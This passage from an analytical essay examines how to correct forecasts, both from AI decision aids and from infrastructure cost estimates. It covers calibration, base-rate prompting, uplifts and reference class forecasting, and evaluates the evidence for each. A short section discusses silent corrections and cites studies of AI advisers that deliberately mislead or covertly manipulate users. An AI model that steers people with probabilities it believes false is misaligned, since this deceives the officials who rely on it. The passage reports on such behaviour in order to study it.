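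The model may have already adjusted its forecast toward the base rate before the supplier corrects it. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes a prompt that tells the model to look for similar events and start from their base rates. If the aid uses such a prompt, its raw 70% may already partly reflect the record of past railways. A correction fitted to the aid's past forecasts accounts for this as long as the prompt stays the same, but a rule that moves every forecast halfway to the base rate does not.

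Önkal, Gönül and Lawrence (2008), in *Judgmental Adjustments of Previously Adjusted Forecasts*, called this danger "double counting". They gave 128 business students expert-adjusted forecasts for 18 artificial share-price series, but did not test for double counting directly. Students who saw only the adjusted forecasts changed 77% of them. Those who also saw the original forecasts changed the same share, but by slightly less. Those who saw the adjusted forecasts with the expert's explanation changed 52%.

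This suggests that the reason for a correction matters more than the raw figure. Yet in the experience of Önkal and colleagues, organisations commonly store both forecasts but very rarely store the reason. The experiment measured acceptance better than it measured good judgement, because the expert's adjustments were no more accurate than the originals. The one gain in accuracy it found was in the ranges the students set around each forecast. These contained the correct value 86% of the time when the students saw only the adjusted forecast, and 95% when they also saw the original and the explanation.

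### Objections to showing both figures

Some users may find two probabilities for the same event confusing. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) cautions that just displaying a confidence value may not help people understand it, and advises designers to translate it into familiar concepts. A designer could write: "About three in ten past rail schemes stayed within their estimate. The model put this one at seven in ten, and we lowered that to five in ten." None of the students in Önkal and colleagues' experiment found the original forecast burdensome, but they were business students with little else to attend to. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella is better off with one number, so for quick decisions the aid could display the corrected figure and put the rest one click away.

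Users may also pick whichever figure suits their case. A promoter will quote the 70%, and an opponent of the railway will quote the 30%. The funder can limit this by naming the corrected forecast as the official one and requiring a written reason for using any other. Hiding the raw forecast would do little to prevent this, since a promoter can give the same business case to another AI model and quote its answer.

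Honest users pose a harder problem for showing both forecasts, because they may settle on a value between the two, as some of the students Önkal and colleagues studied did. An official who chose the midpoint between a raw forecast of 70% and a corrected forecast of 50% would use 60%, which would undo half the correction. If the correction was sound, showing the raw forecast would have made the decision worse.

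People may also anchor on the raw figure and adjust too little from it, as planners do when they add a margin to their original estimate. Showing the base rate first, or asking for the official's own estimate before revealing the model's, could reduce this effect. Officials can also anchor on a corrected figure shown alone, and if the correction is wrong, they see nothing on the screen that would lead them to question it.

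### Whether a silent correction deceives the user

Suppose the model's forecast for a scheme is 70% and the supplier corrects it to 50%. A screen that reads "The model gives this scheme a 50% chance" is then false. A careful supplier would write "Estimated chance: 50%", which is true if 50% is the supplier's best estimate, but the official may still take it for the model's own forecast from the business case. If the supplier expects this mistake and relies on it, the supplier is deceiving the official without stating anything false.

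The best argument for showing only the corrected forecast is that a model has no "own estimate" to conceal. Training also adjusts a model's probabilities, and nobody expects a supplier to show what the forecast would have been before the last round of training. *AIA Forecaster* describes a system that includes Platt scaling, so the corrected probability is the system's forecast. Weather services publish corrected temperatures without the raw ones, and few people would call that deceptive.

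But few people would act differently if they learned that a temperature had been corrected, whereas the official in the double-correction example would have funded the railway if they had known the forecast was already corrected. A false belief about where a figure comes from does harm when it affects how someone uses the figure. This is a risk with decision aids because users often make their own allowance for optimism.

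The supplier's purpose also matters. A supplier who lowers a forecast from 70% to 50% because half of such schemes succeed is trying to tell the truth, while one who shows 40% because officials tend to trust the aid too much is trying to steer them with a number the supplier believes is false. Such steering might work, and Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues (2026) describe an effect of this kind in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*. In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), researchers tested AI advisers that deliberately misled people or distorted information. They concluded that such methods manipulate users without their knowledge or consent, even if they improve accuracy on average, and suggested telling users which style of advice they are getting.

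Users who discover hidden steering may trust the aid less. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants talked with a manipulative AI agent, and some saw disclosures of its tactics. The disclosures reduced the agent's influence on their beliefs and sharply lowered their ratings of its ethics and reliability. Both groups trusted AI in general less after researchers revealed the agent's true incentive. An honest correction should reduce trust less than manipulation does, but a user who finds it by accident may not be able to tell the difference.

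Labelling a figure "adjusted" removes the official's false belief about its source, but the official still doesn't know what to do with it. In an earlier experiment, Önkal and colleagues gave 86 students identical forecasts and told half of them that an expert had adjusted theirs. The students who were told this changed 72% of the forecasts, and the others changed 73%. Students with the "adjusted" forecasts complained that the label was vague, since they didn't know the original value or the reason for the change.

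The label "adjusted" doesn't show whether the forecast was raised or lowered. An "adjusted" 60% could be a 90% that the supplier moved halfway to the 30% base rate, or a 56% that the supplier extremised. An official worried about optimism should leave the first figure alone but might reasonably lower the second. Whatever the law requires suppliers to disclose, they could prevent this confusion with one line: "Lowered from 90% because only three in ten past rail schemes stayed within their estimate."

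## The case for repairing the forecaster instead of its output

Correcting a forecast, openly or silently, leaves the cause of the error in place. Suppose a rail tunnel costs £200 million more than estimated because nobody surveyed the ground. Adding an uplift to the estimate would have given the funder a more realistic budget, but the builders would still have hit the same rock. People who favour repairing the forecaster would have paid for the survey, and they want the supplier of an AI aid to fix the cause of its model's errors in the same way.

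### Bias, error and changes of scope

The construction researcher Peter Love and the management scholars Lavagnon Ika and Jeffrey Pinto are the best-known critics of uplifts for projects. In *Cost overruns in transportation infrastructure projects*, Love, Ahiaga-Dagbui and Irani (2016) distinguish two schools of thought. "Evolution theorists" attribute overruns to changes in a project's scope between conception and completion. "Psycho strategists", their name for Flyvbjerg's side, attribute them to optimism and deception. The paper cites an Australian state auditor's claim that scope changes sometimes account for up to 90% of what people call overruns. If a city adds two stations halfway through a rail project, for example, the final cost covers more railway than the first estimate did.

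Some of the disagreement is about which estimate to measure cost overruns from. Love and colleagues note that Flyvbjerg found an average overrun for roads of 20% above the budget at the decision to build, while Odeck found 7.9% using estimates from detailed planning.

Their main objection to uplifts is that causes of overruns combine. An unfinished design leads to mistakes in the contract documents, the mistakes lead to claims, and the claims delay the work. They argue that a percentage uplift ignores these links. They are only partly right, because the final costs of past projects include the effects of every such chain. But managers can't learn from the percentage which chain threatens their own project or how to break it.

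Love and colleagues use the Edinburgh trams as an example. The original estimate was £320 million, and a reference class of comparable rail projects put the 80th percentile at £400 million. The reported construction cost was £776 million. One project above the 80th percentile does not discredit the method, since one in five should exceed it. The case is better evidence for their point about causes, because an extra £80 million would not have finished the design or moved the pipes on time.

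Estimators can also be too pessimistic. *The cost performance of transportation projects* (Love, Sing and colleagues, 2019) examined about US$14 billion of projects from one public authority in Hong Kong. It found that 47% of the projects deviated from the approved budget, and that the authority both overestimated and underestimated costs. Adding an international uplift would have made the overestimates larger. The Green Book's preference for uplifts based on an organisation's own past errors reduces this risk somewhat.

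Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept that scope changes, geology and bad weather cause overruns, but deny that these are root causes. Planners know such things happen and keep underestimating them. In their account, bias leads planners to leave work out of the plan, and adding it later as a change of scope raises the cost. Love and colleagues had already objected to such explanations, arguing that a "root cause" is often just the point where a researcher stopped investigating.

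Flyvbjerg and colleagues also make a statistical argument, which is harder to dismiss. They tested whether the errors were evenly balanced, as honest mistakes would be, and rejected this at p < 0.001, meaning that balanced errors would produce a record this lopsided less than once in a thousand times. They add that 55 of 58 Australian transport projects in one of Love's own earlier studies cost more than planned. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) replied in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* that the evidence for the planning fallacy rests on flawed methods.

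The test rules out evenly balanced errors among the projects studied, but it does not prove that the estimators were biased. Suppose a ministry chooses between two schemes that would each cost £1 billion. Honest estimators are equally likely to put each one at £900 million or £1.1 billion, and the ministry builds whichever looks cheaper. At least one of the two estimates will be £900 million three times in four, so three-quarters of the schemes it builds will go over budget. Retraining the estimators to be less optimistic would not help, because they are not optimistic. An uplift based on schemes the ministry has built would remove the average error, so finding the cause can strengthen the case for a correction.

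The critics have since moved toward a joint explanation. According to Cantarelli and colleagues, *Moving Beyond the Planning Fallacy* (Ika, Pinto and Love, 2022) argues that bias and error together explain poor performance better than either does alone. Flyvbjerg's side still treats bias as the root cause.

If forecasts are both biased and imprecise, an uplift can correct only the bias. On the 2020 figures, even if officials added the median overrun to every rail estimate, one project in five would still exceed its new budget by about a third or more. Only better knowledge of the individual projects can narrow that spread.

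### Two forecasts of 70%

A similar problem arises with an AI aid. Suppose the aid gives 200 rail schemes a 70% chance of finishing on budget. For 100 of them, it has ground surveys and firm prices from contractors, and 70 finish on budget. For the other 100, it has only the promoter's summary, and 30 finish on budget. Overall, half finish on budget, so a correction fitted to this record turns every 70% into 50%.

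| Forecast | 100 well-founded forecasts (70% succeed) | 100 careless forecasts (30% succeed) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 70% | 70% | 0.29 |
| Corrected | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| From a repaired aid | 70% | 30% | 0.21 |

The correction improves the score but changes no decisions. With the payoffs from the double-correction example (a gain of £110 million if a scheme finishes on budget and a loss of £90 million if it runs over), the official should fund any scheme with a better than 45% chance of finishing on budget. The official funds all 200 schemes using either the raw or the corrected forecasts, for a total gain of £2 billion, but funds only the first 100 using the repaired aid, for a total gain of £5 billion.

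The correction fails here because it uses only the forecast. A supplier who recorded which documents the aid received could fit one correction for surveyed schemes and another for the rest. *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes a related approach that predicts the size of a project's overrun from the project's characteristics. This comes close to repairing the forecaster, but somebody has to think of the right characteristic and record it.

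Better evidence can also separate the strong schemes from the weak ones. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, tested 12 models on 230 past events from the prediction market Polymarket. The models forecast each event at several dates, with and without tools for running calculations and searching the news up to that date. The tools improved the Brier score of all 12 models. With tools, the average score improved from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last third, while forecasts made without tools did not improve. The gains were largest where the models recorded the most new evidence. Most of the events had more than two possible outcomes, so these scores are not comparable with those in the table.

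Even when given evidence, the models did worse than the market. The best model scored 0.546, compared with 0.498 for the market's prices (lower is better). The results still suggest that the rail aid's supplier should check what the model was given to read before adjusting its output.

### Training a model to judge evidence

In an October 2026 study, Igoe and colleagues tested how much a correction adds once a model has been trained for its task. They used three public collections of biological results: how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes cancer cells need to grow, and which genetic variants are associated with which human traits. Each collection supplied 32,000 cases for training and 2,000 for the final test.

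A case consists of a hypothesis and up to 16 results from other experiments, some relevant and some not. The model must estimate the probability that a further experiment, whose result it can't see, supported the hypothesis. One case concerns whether the cancer drug encorafenib raises the activity of a particular gene in a line of stomach cancer cells. In the results given to the model, the drug lowered the gene's activity in lung cells and raised it in skin cells. In the hidden experiment, the gene's activity rose.

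The researchers trained three versions of the open model Qwen3, which they named Ibis0. Two learned by trial and error, one answering at once and the other reasoning in writing first. Each received a reward of 1 minus the squared difference between its stated probability and the outcome, which is highest on average when the stated probabilities are accurate. For the third, the researchers replaced the model's text output with a single number and trained it with a different scoring rule that also rewards accurate probabilities.

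They then recalibrated every model, trained or not, with Platt scaling, the single fitted curve described earlier. For each collection, they fitted the curve on half of the test cases and applied it to the other half, then swapped the halves. The table shows average Brier scores across the three collections, where always answering 50% would score 0.25.

| Model | Raw | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|
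| Qwen3, answering at once | 0.3336 | 0.2315 |
| Qwen3, reasoning first | 0.2973 | 0.2148 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.2879 | 0.2055 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2772 | 0.1997 |
| Ibis0, answering at once | 0.1933 | 0.1920 |
| Ibis0, reasoning first | 0.2069 | 0.2062 |
| Ibis0, single number | 0.1771 | 0.1706 |

Recalibration lowered the scores of the four untrained models by 0.077 to 0.102, but lowered those of the three trained models by only 0.001 to 0.007, because training had already removed most of the error that recalibration could correct.

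The same figures show that recalibration can help almost as much as training. For the version of Qwen3 that reasons first, recalibration improved the score by about 0.08, and training improved it by about 0.09. After recalibration alone, Claude Opus 5 scored better than the trained Qwen3 that reasons first and almost as well as the trained Qwen3 that answers immediately.

Training had a larger advantage over a fitted curve where it improved discrimination, which a fitted curve cannot do. Untrained Qwen3, answering immediately, ranked a true hypothesis above a false one 66% of the time, compared with 82% for the best trained version.

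Training also affected how the model used each piece of evidence. Igoe and colleagues revealed the experimental results one at a time and compared each change in the model's forecast with the change that the outcomes justified. When Qwen3 answered immediately, its changes were about eight times too large before training and close to the right size afterwards, though random variation in its answers somewhat exaggerates the first figure. A fitted curve could also shrink all the changes by one factor, but it could not make relevant results count for more than irrelevant ones. Training helped a little with this in the drug data, where the correlation between the size of a change and the relevance that experts assigned to the evidence rose from 0.07 to 0.22, which is still weak.

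Igoe and colleagues describe their recalibration as a bound on how much of each model's error a post-hoc correction could remove, not as a practical method. They fitted each correction curve to about 1,000 cases with known outcomes from the same collection as the cases it corrected. A laboratory running a new type of experiment would have no such cases, and a curve fitted to its older experiments might not suit the new one.

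But training also needs known outcomes, and the training in this study used 32,000 from each collection. If an aid makes dozens of forecasts a day and their outcomes are known within weeks, its supplier could collect 1,000 outcomes in a few months and use this kind of correction long before having enough to repeat the training.

### Putting the base rate into the model's reasoning

A user who can't retrain a model can still tell it to start from the base rate. This changes how the model makes its forecast instead of adjusting the result afterward. In principle, the model can then stay near the base rate when the evidence is weak and move further from it when the evidence is strong.

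*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* reports the most systematic test of this idea. The researchers compared 37 prompts with a plain request for a probability. They tested four models from 2024 on 100 yes-or-no questions that resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. In the "base rate first" prompt, they asked the model how often similar events had happened and told it to adjust from there. In another prompt, they asked in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur.

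The table shows how selected prompts changed the Brier score. Negative numbers mean better forecasts. The main analysis, unlike the simpler one, allowed for differences between questions and between models.

| Prompt | Main analysis | Simpler analysis |
|---|---|---|
| How many of 100 similar cases | −0.014 | −0.019 |
| Base rate first | −0.011 | −0.016 |
| Several reference classes | −0.004 | −0.009 |
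| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | +0.025 |

The models' average scores ranged from 0.208 to 0.227, so the two best base-rate prompts improved accuracy by roughly 5% to 9%. Neither gain was statistically significant in the main analysis, but both were in the simpler one, even after the researchers corrected for the number of prompts they had tried.

Asking for Bayesian reasoning, a formal method of updating probabilities as evidence comes in, made forecasts clearly worse in both analyses. Those forecasts were an average of 20 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13 points for the plain request. Forecasts further from 50% are penalized more when they are wrong, which may explain some of the decline.

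In a second study, the researchers combined the more promising prompts and added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. The combination of prompts from research on human forecasting amounts to a full set of outside-view instructions. The model had to start with the historical frequency, adjust it for the case at hand, list reasons for and against, imagine how each outcome might have come about, and then say how many of 100 similar cases would end that way. This lowered the Brier score by 0.009, which was not significant. Combining "base rate first" with step-by-step reasoning changed nothing. None of the 18 prompts in this study reliably improved the forecasts, and one written by expert human forecasters made them worse, raising the score by 0.023.

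These results may understate what base-rate prompting can do now. The models are two years old and had no search tools, so they could not look up how often similar events had happened. Telling a model to start from the base rate helps little if its estimate of that rate is wrong.

Supplying the right number can also make the aid worse at telling cases apart, as happened when Igoe and colleagues tried it. A user who puts the 30% figure for rail schemes into the prompt should therefore check whether the aid still distinguishes strong schemes from weak ones.

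More recent forecasting agents can calculate a base rate instead of recalling one. In *Forecast-Dojo*, an agent can search for earlier cases and write code to analyse them. Ye and colleagues list base-rate estimation among the code tool's intended uses, but the agent chooses whether to use it for that. The researchers compared models with all the tools against models with none, so their results don't show how much the base rates contributed.

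### What buyers can repair

Most buyers of an AI aid can't retrain it. A transport ministry that pays for access to a commercial model normally receives the model's answers, while the developer keeps control of the model. Some developers let customers train a version on their own data, and open models such as Qwen3 are free to modify, but the ministry would still have too few cases to train on. Even with a large international database, the 2020 transport study covered only 355 rail projects, about a hundredth of what Igoe and colleagues used from each collection.

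The ministry can still improve what goes into the aid. It can supply ground surveys and contractors' prices, remove promotional material and put the record of past schemes in the prompt. It can also report errors to the developer, though it has little control over when or how the developer fixes them. If better documents don't remove an error, correcting the aid's output may be the only way to deal with it until the developer fixes it.

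A repaired model also needs checking against outcomes, especially on a new type of case. Igoe and colleagues trained the single-number version on two of their three collections at a time and tested it on the remaining one. It scored 0.254 on the drug data, 0.234 on the data about genes that cancer cells need and 0.299 on the data about genetic variants. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25, so the model beat that baseline only on the cancer gene data. Much of the improvement in calibration carried over to the new collection, but almost none of the improvement in discrimination did.

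Even the calibration may have carried over partly because half the hypotheses in every collection were true. A model trained on such balanced cases could easily start with too high an estimate of the chance that a rail scheme will finish on budget, since only 30% do.

Tests on old cases can also overstate a repaired model's accuracy if the outcomes appeared in its training data. In the genetic-variant data, 53% of the results the model had to predict in the test had already appeared as evidence in other cases during training or validation. Removing the affected cases changed the trained models' average Brier scores by at most 0.005, so the overlap made little difference here. Such an overlap could inflate the measured accuracy of a rail aid trained on audits of finished projects much more, because audits often give the final cost.

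## Whether reference class forecasting has improved project decisions

The main precedent for correcting AI output is governments' correction of project estimates, so it matters whether that practice has improved decisions. A corrected estimate can be closer to the final cost and still leave the decision unchanged, or make it worse.

Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 articles on reference class forecasting from 2001 to 2025 and found the evidence generally favourable, with important caveats. Most of the tests they describe measure how close corrected estimates would have come to final costs. Few cover funders' decisions or projects whose planners used the method at the time.

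### Accuracy on finished projects

Bayram and Al-Jibouri back-tested reference class forecasting on 420 completed public buildings in Turkey. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* describes how they calculated uplifts from three-quarters of the buildings and applied them to the rest, so no building's outcome helped to set its own correction. The corrected forecasts were more accurate overall, but the size of the gain depended on how the researchers measured error.

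The same researchers compared the method with several statistical alternatives. Reference class forecasting did best when it started from the rough floor-area estimate planners make before the design is complete. Once the design was finished, simple regression and a small neural network did better. A correction based on similar cases is most useful when planners know little about the case at hand.

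Batselier and Vanhoucke compared reference class forecasting with two standard methods on finished construction projects, including 23 in their later study. One was Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates the likely cost by running the plan many times with randomly varied inputs. The other was earned value management, which projects the final cost from progress and spending so far. Reference class forecasting was more accurate than both, but only when the past projects were similar enough to the one being forecast. It also did better on timeliness, meaning accuracy early enough to act on, and on stability, though the stability result means little because a forecast fixed before work starts can't change.

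Fridgeirsson examined 110 transport projects in Iceland and saw no urgent need for reference class forecasting there. The road administration already based its estimates on its own past data, and those estimates were fairly accurate. An uplift taken from countries with large overruns would probably have made them less accurate.

Some back-tests use a single well-known project. In one, researchers built a reference class from 30 long Chinese bridges and applied it to the Hangzhou Bay Bridge, and the corrected estimates were closer to the final cost than the original ones. This test is easy to pass, because almost any increase improves an estimate that was too low.

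Bordley combined the two views. A Bayesian combination weights each forecast by its precision, which is one divided by the square of its margin of error. Suppose a detailed model estimates a scheme's cost at £1.1 billion, give or take £100 million, and the record of similar schemes suggests £1.3 billion, give or take £200 million. The model's margin is half as large, so its forecast gets four times the weight. The combined forecast is £1.14 billion, give or take about £90 million.

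Bordley's combined forecast had a smaller error than either source alone. However, Cantarelli and colleagues classify the work as modelling of simulated decisions, and Oxford Global Projects describes the data as only eight car-manufacturing plans. Combining two sources with independent errors narrows the range mathematically, so the narrower range isn't evidence that the method works on real projects. If the model's £1.1 billion estimate is optimistic and its stated range is too narrow, the combined forecast will give that estimate too much weight and correct it too little.

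Other results are mixed. In a study of nine US nuclear plants awaiting or undergoing decommissioning, traditional methods could do better at moderate confidence levels, while reference class forecasting tended to do better when planners wanted protection against large overruns. In Saudi Arabia, a model built from the causes of past overruns gave better forecasts than reference class forecasting.

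Several people who assess the method have a stake in it. Oxford Global Projects holds the database behind the British uplifts and was working for the Department for Transport when it concluded that the method was still best practice. A submission to the REF, the UK's national assessment of university research, credits the method to Flyvbjerg and Budzier and cites its use by governments as evidence of impact. Pinto, a prominent critic of uplifts, co-wrote the 2025 review with three others. These interests don't make the findings wrong, but tests by people with no stake deserve extra weight.

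### Choosing the reference class

Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam interviewed 76 project managers and studied 52 projects to see how the choice of reference class affects accuracy. Matching projects on more characteristics made the forecasts more accurate, but each added characteristic left fewer projects in the class and made the results less reliable. Batselier and Vanhoucke tried four classes, from construction in general down to similar work by the same company, and the narrowest gave the most accurate cost forecasts.

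A company may not have enough similar projects to use reference class forecasting. Walczak and Majchrzak tried the method on 65 projects at one chemical company and concluded that it suits only large projects that fall into uniform groups. For a new technology, there may be no similar projects at all. Nobody has built a fusion power plant, so Brown, Lux and Cowan propose comparing one with other projects of similar novelty and complexity. An analyst must then judge which projects are similarly novel.

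The table shows how much the choice of reference class can matter for British transport projects. It compares overruns on UK projects with those in the international classes, which include the UK projects. Overruns are measured against the estimate in the full business case.

| Class | Projects | Median overrun | Mean overrun | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail, UK only | 18 | 12% | 39% | 68% |
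| Rail, all countries | 355 | 19% | 30% | 60% |
| Roads, UK only | 202 | 18% | 20% | 37% |
| Roads, all countries | 977 | 16% | 22% | 47% |
| Bridges and tunnels, UK only | 6 | 51% | 60% | 107% |
| Bridges and tunnels, all countries | 117 | 20% | 28% | 62% |

For a £1 billion rail scheme, an official who budgets at the median would set aside £1.12 billion using the UK class and £1.19 billion using the international one. At the 80th percentile, the UK class gives the larger budget, £1.68 billion compared with £1.60 billion. A promoter who wanted the smallest budget could therefore choose the UK class at the median and the international class at the 80th percentile, and give a respectable reason for either choice.

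These data don't show whether the UK rail figure of 12% or the pooled figure of 19% is right for Britain. Oxford Global Projects found no significant difference between UK and international rail overruns, but the UK sample is too small to rule one out. The 95% confidence interval for the UK median runs roughly from the fifth-lowest overrun in the sample to the fifth-highest and covers more than half of the projects. The 12% is therefore too uncertain to show that UK rail projects overrun less than foreign ones, and the 19% is right for Britain only if UK projects resemble the others.

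The firm uses international data for any class with fewer than 20 UK projects, but that cutoff is a matter of judgement. The UK rail class has 18. If two more projects were added, officials switched to the UK class, and its average stayed about the same, the mean uplift for rail would rise from 30% to almost 40%, even though the two projects would have added little information.

The choice of reference class is harder for bridges and tunnels, where all six UK projects went over budget, by a median of 51%. The rule replaces this with the international figure of 20%, which could be much too low if British projects really are more prone to overruns. For roads, there are 202 UK projects, enough to support a separate class. UK roads differed significantly from roads elsewhere on three of four statistical tests, and Oxford Global Projects recommended using the UK figures. At the 80th percentile,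 the UK figures lower the budget for a £1 billion road from £1.47 billion to £1.37 billion.

An analyst can keep a broad reference class and give more weight to the most similar projects, rather than simply including or excluding each one. In an experiment by Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, this weighting produced better forecasts than regression models. The analyst still has to judge similarity, so someone other than the promoter should set the criteria before seeing how they affect the budget. When two reasonable classes would lead to different decisions, the funder should see both results. The supplier of an AI aid also has to choose a reference class, and should fix it in advance for the same reason.

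### The World Bank's hydropower dams

*Is there a net economic loss from employing reference class forecasting* (Jenkins, Olasehinde-Williams and Baurzhan, 2022) is the most direct test of how the method affects decisions. It covers 57 hydropower projects completed between 1975 and 2015 and partly financed by the World Bank. The researchers asked how reference class forecasting would have changed the bank's decisions, and used the projects' actual results to calculate what those changes would have been worth.

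The correction would have stopped some dams whose costs turned out to exceed their benefits. It would also have stopped some worthwhile dams, and the lost benefits would have been larger than the losses avoided. The researchers concluded that reference class forecasting did not improve the projects' economic performance.

A dam's net value is its benefits minus its costs, both discounted to allow for when they occur. Errors in forecasts of net value were strongly correlated with errors in forecasts of benefits, but only weakly with errors in forecasts of costs. Correcting the cost forecasts therefore did little to identify the bad dams.

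A correction can cause this kind of loss even when its cost figures are right. Suppose two dams each have an estimated cost of $1 billion and expected benefits of $1.2 billion. A 30% uplift raises each cost estimate to $1.3 billion, so the bank rejects both. Suppose each dam would have cost $1.3 billion, but one would have brought benefits of $2 billion and the other $1.1 billion. By rejecting both, the bank has avoided a loss of $200 million but given up a gain of $700 million.

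If the record showed that benefits usually exceeded forecasts by a similar margin, correcting both costs and benefits would have led the bank to fund both dams, for a net gain of $500 million. The Treasury's guidance covers benefits as well as costs, but Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, notes that the Department for Transport applied reference class forecasting only to costs.

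A uniform uplift also doesn't help officials rank projects within a class. Suppose they rank rail schemes by expected benefits per pound of cost. A 30% uplift to costs divides every ratio by 1.3, so a scheme at £2.60 falls to £2, one at £1.30 falls to £1, and the order stays the same. Requiring at least £1 of benefits per pound after the uplift is the same as requiring £1.30 before it. A ranking by total net benefit can change, because the uplift adds more pounds to expensive schemes, but the change doesn't reflect which schemes are likely to overrun.

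Uplifts can improve the ranking of projects from different classes. Applying the mean uplifts for rail (30%) and roads (22%) reduces a railway's benefits from £1.50 to about £1.15 per pound of cost, and a road's from £1.45 to about £1.19, so the road now ranks higher. This doesn't help a ministry choose between two railways, because both get the same uplift.

The hydropower study covers only projects the World Bank had already chosen to finance. If the bank had screened out most of the bad proposals, a second filter would mainly have removed good ones. A development bank with weaker screening might gain more from a correction.

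Economists also disagree about how good dams are as investments. *Were the hydro dams financed by the World Bank* (Awojobi and Jenkins, 2015) found that 58 dams produced benefits worth 1.5 times their costs, despite an average real cost overrun of 27%. *The Economic Performance of Hydropower Dams Supported by the World Bank Group* (Baurzhan, Jenkins and Olasehinde-Williams, 2021) estimated the net benefits of the bank's dams at more than half a trillion dollars, although 70% of them went over budget.

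By contrast, Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2014) argued in *Should We Build More Large Dams* that large dams generally cost too much to give a positive return. The average cost overrun in their data was 96%. Part of the dispute is therefore about which published record of past dams to use as the reference class, and that choice can decide whether a dam is built. Suppose a planned dam has expected benefits of 1.5 times its estimated cost. If the cost estimate is raised by 27%, the ratio falls to about 1.18 and the dam still looks worthwhile. If it is raised by 96%, the ratio falls to about 0.77, and the expected costs exceed the benefits.

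### What happened after uplifts became compulsory

Back-tests can't show how people respond to a correction, because the promoters of the projects in them didn't expect one. Park therefore studied 39 large UK transport projects that received government approval after uplifts became mandatory in 2003 and finished before 2019. Their average overrun was 5%, and 62% stayed within budget. The average overrun in the Mott MacDonald study of earlier projects was 38%.

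The fall from 38% to 5% overstates how much cost overruns shrank. The earlier figure covers 50 public projects of many kinds, including hospitals and prisons, while 35 of the 39 later projects were roads. Roads had an average overrun of about 20% in Flyvbjerg's earlier data, which is a fairer starting point. Park also measured later overruns against budgets that included contingency, and from estimates that planners made after completing the design, when much of the usual cost growth had already happened.

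Adding an uplift to the budget lowers the measured overrun even if the road costs the same. Suppose a road estimated at £100 million ends up costing £120 million, a 20% overrun. If officials add the 15% median uplift from the 2004 guidance, the budget becomes £115 million and the overrun falls to about 4%. Park found an average of 4.7% for roads, so the uplift alone could account for nearly all of the improvement from 20%. More realistic budgets are useful to a treasury, but they don't show that the government chose better roads or built them more cheaply.

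Park also compared the UK with the United States, where planners of 68 large projects had used Monte Carlo simulation. American budgets were supposed to be sufficient 70% of the time but were sufficient only 53% of the time. British budgets were supposed to be sufficient half the time and were sufficient slightly more often. This favours the British method, though the two countries differ in other ways. For roads alone, the difference in average overruns was not significant at the 5% level. Overruns also varied more in Britain, where the worst project cost 176% more than its budget.

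*The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches* (Liu, Wehbe and Sisovic, 2010) found a similar pattern at an Australian state road authority. The authority's manual told estimators to choose a contingency within a range based on past projects, such as 10% to 20% for a detailed estimate. The study compared the results with those of the conventional approach, in which estimators add a percentage based on experience, and risk-based estimating, in which experts assess the risks of each component and a simulation combines them. The last column of the table is the root-mean-square error, calculated here from the average error and the spread.

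| Method | Projects | Average error | Spread (standard deviation) | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges based on past projects | 36 | 9.7% under budget | 14.5 points | 17% |
| Conventional percentage | 38 | 3.9% over budget | 10.1 points | 11% |
| Risk-based estimating | 11 | 3.5% under budget | 6.0 points | 7% |

The road authority's method had a larger overall error than the conventional one because it replaced a small average overrun with a larger average underspend and didn't reduce the spread of errors. Liu and colleagues still called it more accurate because three-quarters of its projects stayed within budget, and they were more likely to do so than projects using the conventional method. They warned that persistent underspending can prevent an organisation from funding other projects.

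The comparison is rough because the risk-based projects were water schemes, and the conventional figures came from a survey that only 41 of 200 managers returned. Those managers could also measure costs against budgets that they and the client had revised during the work, which would make the conventional method look better than it was.

### How promoters respond to a known uplift

A promoter who knows the uplift in advance can cancel it. Suppose a promoter privately expects a railway to cost £1.3 billion but would normally announce £1 billion. If officials will add 30%, the promoter can submit £770 million, which the uplift raises to about £1 billion. Cantarelli and colleagues cite several studies that warn of this.

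The damage can spread to other projects. The final cost of £1.3 billion is 69% above the submitted estimate, so an analyst who later updates the uplifts will see a larger bias and raise them. The new uplift will be too high for honest promoters, giving them a reason to lower their own estimates. Someone who writes a business case for an AI aid could likewise make the case more optimistic if they know the supplier always lowers the forecast.

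Kahneman and Flyvbjerg disagreed about how well the method handles deliberate understatement. Flyvbjerg wrote in 2006 that it had little potential where political pressure was the main cause of error. Kahneman told Park in 2015 that it should reduce every kind of bias, provided independent agencies do the checking. Park reads the British results as support for Kahneman, but they can't show whether the original estimates were optimistic or dishonest, because an uplift reduces the measured overrun in either case.

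The road data give some evidence that promoters didn't completely cancel the uplift. If they had, overruns against the approved budget would have stayed near 20%. Park's average overrun was 4.7%, with a 95% range from about 9% under budget to 18% over, so even the top of the range is below 20%. Promoters could still have cancelled part of the uplift, or all of it if better designs lowered overruns at the same time.

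A promoter can also leave the estimate unchanged and spend the reserve added to it. In *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, Themsen (2019) followed a Danish programme to replace all the country's railway signals. In January 2009, Parliament granted the programme 23.6 billion kroner, a budget the railway agency had set using reference class forecasting. In November 2015, the agency announced that the work was proving harder than expected. Its chief executive, its chief financial officer and the programme's director resigned soon afterwards. Over the next two years, the new managers announced that they would spend the entire reserve of 4.3 billion kroner, finish at least nine years late and scale back the programme.

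Themsen concludes that the method did not produce an accurate estimate, and argues that no technique can remove bias because the people and organisations that produce an estimate always shape it. As with the Edinburgh trams, one failed project is weak evidence for such a broad claim. Spending a reserve also doesn't prove waste, because reserves exist to cover real problems.

The Danish case is better evidence against judging projects by cost alone. Managers who run short of money can deliver less, or deliver late, and still report spending close to the budget. A study that measured only cost overruns might count such a project as a modest failure or even a success.

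### What evidence would settle the question

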